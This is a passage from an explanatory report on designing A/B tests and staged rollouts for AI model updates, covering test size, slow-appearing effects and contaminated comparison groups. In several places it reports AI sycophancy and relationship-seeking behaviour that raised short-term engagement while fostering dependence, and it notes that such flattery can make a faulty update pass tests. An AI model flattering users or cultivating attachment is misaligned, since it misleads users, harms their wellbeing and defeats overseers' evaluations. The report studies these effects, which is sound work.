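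Complete reversals like the one in the table seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom did not consider reversals a common problem. In 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95% of the time. But public evidence on reversals is scarce, partly because companies usually stop bad experiments early.

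Changes to the quality of content can have opposite effects on use in the short and long term. Facebook stopped applying some of its rules against low-quality posts, such as clickbait, to the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube showed people fewer "trashy" videos, they watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but more than the comparison group after three months. Flattery from an AI model may work in a similar way, if people enjoy it at first and later stop trusting the answers.

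Slow effects are also hard to detect early. The experts reported that a change in how a social media platform ranks posts can take about a month to reach half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, only 1 − 2^(−7/30) ≈ 15% of it is present after a week. Detecting an effect that small takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full one.

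Dependence is even harder to measure, because a person who depends on a chatbot keeps coming back to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied dependence in a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal calculations to increase or reduce behaviour that invites a relationship with the user, such as joking or talking about its supposed feelings. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

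In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. If the gap shrank evenly, a one-week test would have shown an advantage of about 10 points. Meanwhile, people became more attached, and their sadness at the end of conversations rose in all groups, but faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more developed this pattern.

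Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking had no effect on loneliness, depression or general wellbeing after four weeks, so the attachment did no measurable harm or good in that time. A longer test would have corrected an operator's estimate of how engaging the model is, but it would not have revealed the attachment unless the operator had asked about it, because return visits could have stayed high throughout.

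Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI model, or to no AI, and those with a model discussed personal problems with it 12 times. People with the flattering model found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one. But after three weeks they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent as much time with other people. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so an operator could detect it with about 400 people per group. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because flattery is especially likely to matter when people discuss personal problems.

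### The four-week study by MIT and OpenAI

OpenAI had helped to run a test of this kind before the April update. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of talking to ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

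Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it at the end than those who used text. Discussing personal topics led to slightly more loneliness, but less dependence, than letting people discuss topics of their own choice. Researchers can therefore compare versions of a chatbot on such outcomes within a month, with about a thousand people.

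The study's most striking result was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a time, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season or holidays, caused the small falls in loneliness and social contact across all conditions.

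Adjusting for time can also remove part of a new version's effect, because the version may itself make people talk for longer. Participants with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day talking, and those with text averaged 4.35. An operator deciding on a release should count any extra time as part of the effect, and the simplest way is to compare everyone assigned to each version, without adjusting for how much they used it.

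Harms may also take longer than a month to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But the study did not assign people at random, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered the second survey. An operator's survey of its own users would also be less reliable if people dissatisfied with one version were less likely to reply.

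### What OpenAI changed after the rollback

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some updates early. Volunteers can describe problems that ratings miss, but they are not a random comparison group. OpenAI also promised to improve its A/B tests but did not specify which outcomes it would add.

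OpenAI made GPT-5, which was less flattering than GPT-4o, its default model in August 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). After the release, it examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. OpenAI can therefore measure such outcomes, but these figures don't show whether GPT-5 made them more or less common. A randomised test would need about 16,000 people on each version to detect a rise in attachment from 0.15% to 0.30% of users, which is a small share of ChatGPT's users.

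Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's newer method of replaying real conversations could reveal flattery in a single reply before release, but it could not show whether users become dependent on the model.

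Return visits remained important to OpenAI. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

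## How many users should be in the test

A larger test makes the operator less likely to give everyone else the worse version of a tool afterwards, but it puts more people on that version while it runs. The test's regret is the total benefit lost in these two ways, compared with giving every user the better version from the start. The best test size keeps regret as low as possible.

Standard rules for choosing the size of a test limit the chance of error but leave out these losses. They give the same number of users whether the decision will affect ten thousand people or a billion.

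### A formula for the best size

Feit and Berman (2019), in *Test & Roll*, derived the size with the lowest expected regret for tests in marketing, where a company tries two emails or web pages on some customers and uses the better one for the rest. For an AI tool, the operator would give n users the old version and n others the new one, then give everyone who remains whichever version did better. The best size for each group is

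n* = √(N/4 · (s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²) − ¾(s/σ)².

- N is the number of people the decision affects, including those in the test.
- s is the standard deviation of the outcome from one user to the next, or the noise. If the outcome is success or failure, s is at most 0.5, which it reaches when half the users succeed.
- σ measures how much versions tend to differ. Feit and Berman treat the true average of each version as a random draw from one normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of that distribution.

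Suppose the outcome is whether a user completes a task, with s = 0.5 and σ = 0.01. Two versions will then differ by about 1.1 percentage points on average. The ratio s/σ is 50, its square is 2,500, and three quarters of that is 1,875. For a population of a million,

n* = √(250,000 × 2,500 + 1,875²) − 1,875 ≈ 23,200.

For a population of 10,000,

n* = √(2,500 × 2,500 + 1,875²) − 1,875 = 3,125 − 1,875 = 1,250.

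A standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference needs about 39,200 users per group in both cases. Together, the two groups would need nearly eight times as many users as the smaller service has.

The formula comes from the expected gain over choosing a version at random:

(N − 2n) × σ/√π × 1/√(1 + s²/(nσ²)).

The first factor is the number of people who benefit from the decision, which shrinks as the test grows. The second is the average gain per person from having the better version. The third measures how reliable the test is, and rises from 0 towards 1 as n increases. The total gain is largest at n*, the positive solution of 4σ²n² + 6s²n − Ns² = 0.

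A test with 1,250 users per group is useful, even though it looks useless by ordinary standards. Its typical error is two percentage points, nearly twice the average difference between versions, and an operator relying on it would choose the worse version 30% of the time. Without any data, the operator would choose the worse version half the time. Most of the mistakes made with the test also matter little, because they happen when the versions are almost equal. The test provides 43% of the gain from knowing the better version in advance, or about 24 more completed tasks among 10,000 users. With a million users, the best test provides 91% of the gain.

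An operator doesn't need to get the size exactly right. For the million users, a test a quarter as large as n* would capture 83% of the possible gain, and one four times as large would capture 80%.

Feit and Berman estimated σ from 2,101 past tests of web pages. For a page with 100,000 expected visitors, the formula gives 2,284 per group, compared with 18,468 for a standard test:

| Design | Expected clicks |
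|---|---|
| No test, version chosen at random | 68,000 |
| Standard test | 69,060 |
| Test with the best size | 69,536 |
| Continuous adjustment | 69,672 |
| Better version known in advance | 69,693 |

In the continuous design, a program keeps shifting visitors towards the version that is doing better. This design gains 136 more clicks than the best fixed test, but it is harder to run.

The groups should be equal only if the operator knows equally little about both versions. If it knows less about the new version, Feit and Berman recommend giving that version to more users, even though an even split gives the most precise comparison. They also find that a small comparison group is best when the operator strongly expects the new version to perform better. Operators of AI tools usually have months of records on the old version, although background drift makes those records less reliable.

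### What N should count

A company that emails a mailing list knows N. For a website, Feit and Berman use the traffic expected for some period after the test. For an AI tool, that period ends when the next update replaces the winner, because the decision no longer affects anyone after that. The table applies the formula to a tool that people use 10,000 times a day, counting uses instead of people.

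| Time until the next update | N | Uses per group | Share of all uses in the test | Chance of choosing the worse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 1,250 | 25% | 30% |
| 10 days | 100,000 | 6,250 | 12.5% | 18% |
| 100 days | 1,000,000 | 23,200 | 4.6% | 10% |

Frequent updates call for tests with fewer users, even though each test then takes up a larger share of the time between updates. An operator that replaces its model every day gains little from knowing precisely which of yesterday's versions was better.

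But the effects of a decision sometimes outlast the next update. An instruction in the system prompt may stay in place through several changes of model, and Cursor trains each version of its coding model from the one before. N should then include uses after the next update too, so the test should be larger.

Counting uses also overstates the evidence, because many of them come from the same people. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, measured this problem in tests at Meta and corrected for it by calculating how many independent days of data a test is worth. If the daily results had a correlation of 0.2 with each other, for example, 14 days would be worth only

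14/(1 + 13 × 0.2) ≈ 3.9

days with new users each day.

### Why a test should include at most a third of the users

Feit and Berman's formula needs an estimate of σ, which an operator without a record of past tests doesn't have. Such an operator can still rule out some test sizes. In *How Much to Experiment?*, Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026) proved that, with two versions, a test on more than a third of the population always has a higher expected regret than a test on exactly a third, however large the difference between the versions and however noisy the data.

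Let m be the number of users in both groups together, τ the true difference between the versions, and e(m) the chance that the test picks the worse one. Then

regret = |τ| × m/2 + |τ| × (N − m) × e(m).

The first term is the loss during the test, when half of the m users have the worse version. The second is the expected loss afterwards.

A large test is most useful when the difference is tiny compared with the noise. With almost no data, the operator's choice is a coin toss, so e(m) is close to ½. More data lowers it slowly, in proportion to the square root of the number of users, so e(m) ≈ ½ − c√m for some small constant c. The regret is then approximately

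|τ| × (N/2 − c(N − m)√m).

To minimise it, the operator has to make (N − m)√m as large as possible. Its slope is (N − 3m)/(2√m), which is positive until m = N/3 and negative afterwards. Beyond a third, the loss from adding another user to the test exceeds the gain from the extra information. If the difference between the versions is larger, a smaller test already makes mistakes rare, so the best size is below a third. Feit and Berman's formula also approaches this limit as σ shrinks, with n* approaching N/6 for each of the two groups, or N/3 in total.

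The best test size is at most a third, and it can be far smaller. Kawato and Sakaguchi calculated it for several ratios of difference to noise, which the table converts into differences between success rates near 50%.

| True difference between versions | Best share of 1,000 users | Best share of 20,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points | 32.8% | 25.9% |
| 3.5 points | 30.5% | 13.1% |
| 7.1 points | 24.6% | 5.6% |
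| 14.1 points | 14.7% | 2.0% |

They also ran simulations with data from an American trial of job training. In a population of 20,000, a test on half the people led to the worse choice 14.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a test on a third. But the larger test had 13% higher regret, because more people received the worse option during it.

The result depends on several assumptions. The operator runs one test with equal groups, knows N, and then gives everyone else the version with the higher average, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. The measured difference follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation in large tests of common outcomes. The loss is the difference in average outcomes, with nothing added for launching a version or for severe harm.

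With more than two versions, the limit depends on whether their outcomes are equally noisy. If they are, it rises to about 34% for three versions and 40% for ten. If the noise can differ even slightly, there is no general limit, because a noisier version is more likely to come first by luck and a larger test may be worthwhile to correct this.

If a tool has steady traffic and all its users are in the test, a test that takes up a third of the uses before the next update also takes up a third of the time. Xu and colleagues recommend testing for at least a week to measure an effect. A test that long would fit only if updates were at least three weeks apart. An operator that updates weekly would have to decide after little more than two days, before seeing how people use the tool over a full week.

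### Days of testing against days of detection

In these models, people outside the test lose nothing while they wait, like customers who have not yet received an email. But if a new version of an AI tool is better, users lose out each day they wait for it.

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, can include this delay. Suppose an update is bad with probability p. A bad update costs each user who has it h per day, and a good one gives each user b per day. After a full release, the operator needs D days to detect a bad update and roll it back. Alternatively, it gives the update to a share q of users for T days and then makes the right decision. The expected losses per user are

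full release: p·h·D

test: p·h·q·T + (1 − p)·b·(1 − q)·T.

In the second line, the first term is the harm to people who test a bad update, and the second term is the benefit everyone else misses while a good update is in testing.

Suppose one update in ten is bad and does five times as much harm per day as a good update does good (p = 0.1 and h = 5b). A week-long test on half the users then has an expected loss of 4.9b, of which 1.75b is harm from bad updates and 3.15b is delayed benefit from good ones. A full release has an expected loss of 7b if detecting a bad update takes 14 days, so the test is better. If detection takes three days, the full release loses 1.5b and is better. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update after about three days, while the memory bug in Claude Code lasted 15 days.

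The two designs lose the same amount when

D = T × (q + (1 − p)(1 − q)b/(p·h)),

which is 9.8 days in the example. The table shows how this threshold depends on the severity of the harm, with p = 0.1 and a one-week test. The test is better if detection after a full release would take longer than the time shown.

| Daily harm of a bad update, compared with the benefit of a good one | Threshold with half the users in the test | Threshold with 1% in the test |
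|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35 days | 62 days |
| 5 times | 9.8 days | 12.5 days |
| 20 times | 5.1 days | 3.2 days |
| 100 times | 3.8 days | 0.7 days |

When the possible harm is moderate, testing an update on 1% of users is worse than an even split, because it withholds a probably good update from the other 99%. When the possible harm is more than nine times the benefit, the 1% test is better. It is also more practical in that case, because severe faults can usually be detected with less data, while a 1% test could easily miss a moderate fault.

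The model overstates the benefit of testing because it assumes that the test always gives the right answer. If the test misses a share u of bad updates, and the operator then needs D days to detect them after release, the loss with testing rises by p·u·h·D. With D = 14 and u = 0.2, the total rises from 4.9b to 6.3b, still below the 7b of a full release. But OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update measured outcomes that flattery could improve. When a fault can improve the measured outcomes, u is close to 1 and the test only adds delay.

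T isn't fixed either. Sigerson and colleagues cite evidence that most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, and operators can shorten them by stopping early. Each day from the fifth day on, Perini and colleagues' method estimates the probability that the test would end in favour of the new version, and stops the test if this probability is very high or very low. On about 2,000 past tests, it reduced the average length from 14 days to about 8, although an undecided test could run for 17. In the illustration, this reduction would lower the threshold for D from 19.6 days to 11.2.

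Google generally prefers a longer period of errors for a few users to a short spike in errors for everyone, partly because it assumes that engineers need about as long to detect and reverse a fault in either case. That assumption is reasonable for crashes and failed requests, but slightly worse answers may take much longer to detect in a small group.

### Harm that a rollback does not undo

The illustration assumes that harm stops when users return to the old version. Google notes that its own simple model of failed requests doesn't cover incidents such as a data leak, where a rollback can't make the information private again.

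Suppose a bad update does each user a single harm H the first time they use it. If everyone uses the tool on the first day, a full release loses p·H per user, however quickly the operator rolls it back. A test loses p·H·q plus the cost of delay. The test is then better whenever

p·H > (1 − p)·b·T,

and neither the detection time nor the share in the test affects the answer. In the example, H would have to exceed the benefit of having a good update for 63 days. Losing a year's work to a faulty coding agent would probably qualify, but one bad answer would not.

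Some lasting harm could build up gradually. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who do a task either with their own skill or with AI, and who lose skill when they rely on AI. In the model, a temporary increase in the benefit of AI can leave people dependent on it after the benefit has returned to its earlier level. If real users behave this way, rolling back an update that encouraged dependence would not undo that dependence.

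When a release is hard to undo, an operator benefits from going slowly even if it expects the update to be good. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning from wider use of a technology from learning that comes with time, such as discovering a side effect that takes months to appear. Wider use provides more evidence but may spread lasting harm, while waiting delays the benefits. They show that a regulator who doesn't know what a developer has learned gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how fast the technology can spread and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. Their model assumes the technology can never be scaled back, so the argument applies to an AI update only to the extent that its effects persist after the operator rolls it back.

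*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives a method for choosing how many users receive the update at each stage. The operator first sets a budget for the total harm of the rollout and a small probability of exceeding it. At each stage, a program includes as many users as it can within that limit, up to half of them, so the rollout expands faster when the results rule out serious harm. In a simplified case, the budget is 100 extra failed tasks, and the operator is almost certain that the update lowers the success rate by no more than five percentage points. The first stage can then include 100/0.05 = 2,000 tasks. If the results show that the drop is almost certainly no more than one point, the first stage has used at most 20 of the budget, and the next can include 80/0.01 = 8,000 tasks.

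When harm could be severe, this design is more suitable than minimising average regret because it limits the chance of a very bad result. But the budget counts only harm that the operator measures during the rollout, so a leak that nobody notices doesn't count towards it.

### Several outcomes and later decisions

A test that is large enough for one outcome may be far too small for another. With 23,200 uses of the new version, an operator can usually tell which version completes more tasks. But a dangerous reply that occurs once in 100,000 uses would not appear in about four out of five such tests. Before the test, the operator therefore has to identify which outcomes could change its decision, and either make the test large enough for the rarest of them or look for that harm in another way. It also needs to decide how many completed tasks would make up for one dangerous reply. Feit and Berman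 avoid this trade-off by measuring everything as profit.

The rule of choosing whichever version did better, by however little, also ignores the cost of changing versions. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) adds a fixed cost for each launch, such as maintenance, and finds that methods that require evidence before a launch have lower regret once this cost exceeds a few percent of the size of a typical real effect.

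How much evidence to require depends on how the operator weighs losses against gains. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues studied this with Netflix data in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024). For one group of tests, requiring a change to pass the usual 5% significance threshold before launch made sense only if a loss mattered about 60 times as much as a gain of the same size, or if each launch required roughly a year's work by several engineers. Weighing losses that heavily might be reasonable for a model that gives medical advice, though it would be strange for choosing a film's artwork.

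Operators with many possible updates must also choose between running a few large tests and many small ones, because users in one test may be unavailable for another. Sudijono and colleagues found that, if tests cost nothing, Netflix would gain more by replacing its usual tests of several million users with many more, much smaller ones. Trying more ideas raises the chance of finding a very good one. The finding assumes that the company has enough additional ideas of the same quality, and it applies better to small changes in a prompt than to new models, which are expensive to train.

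Finally, a test can be useful after the operator has made its decision. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) points out that the first small ramps also produce feedback that guides later development. σ also comes from past tests, so an operator that hasn't run any can't calculate the best size for a new one.

This kind of learning can justify a larger test than the formula gives. A test with 1,250 users per group can improve the choice between two versions, but its typical error of two points leaves the size of the improvement very uncertain. Stopping early makes this problem worse. Perini and colleagues warn that a test that stops as soon as the results look good tends to exaggerate the effect, because lucky fluctuations help trigger the stop. An operator that wants to know how much a training method helped, in order to decide whether to use it again, should correct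 for this exaggeration or keep the test running.

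## Whether a comparison group lasts while models keep changing

A test of the right size can still fail if the comparison group doesn't stay on the old version until the end. People in that group may drop out, get the new version some other way or be affected by colleagues who use it. The operator may also change one of the versions before the test ends. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from trials that compared people with AI to people without it, which is harder to maintain than a comparison between two versions of a tool.

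### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The developers described more than 800 tasks they planned to do in their own projects. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

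| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable, mainly because more developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

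Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submit, but those tasks are no longer typical. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 50% on the other five. The average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back three of the tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the remaining seven is

(5 × 10% + 2 × 50%)/7 ≈ 21%.

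The trial then underestimates how much time AI saves. The same happens if the people who gain most from AI refuse to join. METR therefore thinks AI probably speeds these developers up more than it has estimated.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a bigger problem because it makes the two sets of completed tasks different. If developers give up on the longest tasks, the ones they finish without AI will be shorter on average, which again hides some of AI's benefit.

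METR is considering randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person would use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power. Surveys are easier but less reliable. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but developers in METR's first trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also expects that randomised trials could become more expensive as doing tasks without AI takes increasingly more effort than doing them with it.

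### A comparison group that keeps a working tool

When an operator tests a model update, people in the comparison group keep the model they already had, so they have much less reason to leave than people denied AI altogether. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives a rough idea of the difference. Merali randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. People with any of the models earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished their tasks faster. Among the models, each year of progress cut the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, a model three months newer would save about 2%, or half a minute on a 25-minute task, and few people would drop out of a test over that.

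Some updates make a much bigger difference. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of a set of programming tasks and GPT-5 solved 74.9%, though the test setups differed. Merali's figure of 8% may also be too low for coding agents, because the participants used chat windows with few tools. A programmer who has read about a jump as big as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5 will want the new model, as METR's developers wanted AI.

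The software in an operator's test records whatever users do in the tool, so users don't choose which tasks to submit, but they can take a task to a different tool. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, reports that 82.4% of 170 active users had two or more assistants. New models also attract users quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that use of a new model on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, jumped at first and levelled off within a few weeks.

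If both groups use rival tools equally, the comparison remains fair and shows what the update does for people who have alternatives. But if people on the old version take their hardest tasks elsewhere, that version handles easier work and looks better than it is. Reporting which tasks each group brings, as Li recommends, would reveal this.

The small difference between versions keeps people in the test, but it also makes the effect harder to measure. METR's interval for new developers extends about 12 points on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to one point on either side would take about 12² = 144 times as much data, or nearly 7,000 developers instead of 47. The operator of a popular coding tool has that many users, but few outside researchers could recruit them.

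### GitHub Copilot at three companies

The largest experiments on coding tools show what happens when a comparison group gets access early. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials of GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as programmers typed. Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company ran the trials to help decide how widely to adopt it. The main outcome was the weekly number of pull requests, which programmers use to submit finished work for review.

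| Company | Dates of the experiment | Developers | Effect of using Copilot on pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Third company | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

The combined effect has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%, a wide range for about 5,000 developers. Programmers' output varies a lot from week to week, and in two of the trials the groups' use of Copilot differed only briefly.

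At Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5% by mid-March. Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI coding tools and asked for access. Cui and colleagues add that some of these developers' teams were working on AI products. The third company never had a lasting comparison group because it invited all its developers, in random order, within about six weeks. Accenture kept its comparison group for the planned five months but had few participants.

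We can calculate how much this weakens a test. Let a be the share of the first group that uses the new tool, c the share of the comparison group that does, and E the average effect on people who use it. If E is the same in both groups, the measured difference between them is

D = aE − cE = (a − c)E.

As the gap in use (a − c) shrinks, so does the difference in outcomes, and the amount of data needed to detect that difference grows in proportion to 1/(a − c)².

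| Experiment and date | Use in the first group | Use in the comparison group | Data needed, relative to a full contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, mid-March 2023 | 42.5% | about 1% | 6 times |
| Microsoft, January 2024 | 75.6% | 64.0% | 74 times |
| Accenture, April 2024 | 69.4% | 24.4% | 5 times |

An analyst who knows how many people in each group used the tool can estimate its effect by dividing the difference in outcomes, D, by the gap in use, a − c. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than the others, and the gap in use averaged about 18 percentage points. Dividing 3.9% by 0.18 gives an effect of about 22%. The division also raises the standard error from 3.8 to 22, so this result could easily be due to chance. For their main estimates, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks in which the gap was widest.

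The comparison group lasted better in a later experiment with an office tool, Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 firms, half of whom were randomly chosen to receive the tool. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), most firms kept to the random allocation for the full six months. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, so most employees would have gone without the tool anyway. Some people in the comparison group still obtained a licence, and everyone could use ChatGPT.

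The operator of an online tool assigns each user a version through its own servers, so it doesn't depend on managers to keep the groups apart. It can therefore prevent most direct contamination, in which people in the comparison group get the new version. Those people may still demand the update or cancel their subscriptions, and business customers may insist on an exception.

### When a model changes during the test

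The operator can also spoil a comparison by changing a version while the test is running. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies, nearly all randomised trials, of how AI affects people's performance. One described how, while the team was preparing its study, the provider updated a publicly available model, which then refused far more requests. The team could no longer use the earlier version. During a three-month study, such an update could give some participants a noticeably different model from others without the researchers knowing.

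Paskov and colleagues explain that a comparison can stay valid after a change if the change reaches all participants at the same time and affects them alike. Suppose an operator compares two versions of a chatbot for four weeks and, after two weeks, adds a safety filter that blocks some legitimate requests. The table shows the share of tasks that users complete.

| Period | Old version | New version | Difference |
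|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 70% | 74% | +4 points |
| Weeks 3 and 4, if both versions get the filter | 67% | 71% | +4 points |
| Weeks 3 and 4, if only the new version gets it | 70% | 71% | +1 point |

If both versions get the filter, the difference stays at four points. If only the new version gets it, the average difference over the four weeks is 2.5 points. That is a correct estimate of what people gained from a product that changed halfway through, but the operator probably wants to know the gain from the new model alone, which is four points, or from the product it would now release, which is one point.

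A uniform change can also affect the two versions differently, for example if the filter blocks more of the new model's replies. The comparison is still fair each week, but the overall result is again an average over a changing product. Cui and colleagues think Copilot probably received updates during their experiments, so their 26% is such an average.

Keeping model versions fixed avoids the problem. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers guarantee researchers an unchanged model for the length of a study and label each version clearly. An operator can do this for its own tests, but it has to keep the system prompt, default settings and serving software unchanged as well as the weights. It must also postpone other improvements or make them in both groups.

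If a second update can't wait, the operator can assign it randomly within each group, so that half the people on the old model and half of those on the new one get it. The operator can then estimate the effect of each update and check whether the two interfere with each other, but has to run four combinations instead of two.

### Colleagues who share work

Even when everybody keeps their assigned version, one person's access can affect others. Paskov and colleagues' experts considered this spillover a particular risk in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces.

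Suppose a team has ten programmers who each complete ten tasks a week. A new version of their coding assistant lets a user complete two more, but colleagues have to review the extra code. Reviewing each extra task takes as long as completing half a task, and the team shares the reviewing evenly.

| | Tasks per person with the new version | Tasks per person with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Whole team on the old version | – | 10 |
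| Five people on each version | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Whole team on the new version | 11 | – |

With five people on each version, the team produces ten extra tasks a week and loses five to reviewing, which is half a task per person. Comparing the two halves suggests that the new version adds two tasks per person a week, but moving the whole team to it adds only one. Reviewing slows both halves equally, so it drops out of the comparison, just as background drift does.

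Open-source projects provide some evidence for this effect. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) estimates that Copilot increased the number of reviews by core developers by about 6%. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that core contributors submitted less code of their own, relative to other contributors, after Copilot's launch. It puts the drop at 43%, although its coefficient of −0.357 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to 30%. Its difference-in-differences estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption.

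Spillover can also hide a benefit. If people with the new version pass on better code or a useful technique, those on the old version improve too, and the measured difference shrinks. Dillon and colleagues found few differences between workers who had many close coworkers with access to Microsoft 365 Copilot and workers who had few. But the median worker had only one close coworker with access, so larger effects could still appear when a whole department has the tool.

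### What it costs to assign whole teams

An operator can prevent most spillover between groups by assigning whole teams, so that colleagues who review each other's code all have the same version. In its Copilot experiment, Microsoft assigned 1,130 developers by team, with an average of 6.2 people per team, and the other 616 individually.

The cost is a loss of statistical power, because people in a team resemble each other. They work on the same product, under the same manager and to the same deadlines, so a tenth person from one team adds less information than a person from a new team. Let m be the number of people in a team, σ² the variance of the outcome between people, and ρ the correlation between two members of the same team. The variance of the team's average is

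(1/m²) × (mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If members were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. A test that assigns teams therefore needs

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times as many people as one that assigns individuals. Perini and colleagues' correction for repeated days of data has the same form, with days in place of colleagues.

| People per group | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
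| 6.2 (a Microsoft team) | 1.05 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 50 (a department) | 1.5 times | 3.5 times | 5.9 times |
| 1,000 (a company) | 11 times | 51 times | 101 times |

Assigning developers by small team loses a modest amount of information. With ρ = 0.1, Microsoft's 1,130 developers would provide as much information as about 740 assigned individually. Assigning whole companies loses far more, even if their employees resemble each other only slightly.

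Medical researchers have long faced the same choice when assigning patients or whole clinics to a treatment. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advise assigning the smallest practical units. They point out that contamination reduces the measured effect predictably, and that enlarging a trial to allow for it often takes fewer people than assigning groups. If a share c of the comparison group gets the new version and everyone in the other group uses it, the test needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many people as it would without contamination. With 10% contamination, the multiplier is 1.23, compared with 1.5 for assigning small teams with ρ = 0.1. The two multipliers are equal when contamination reaches about 19%.

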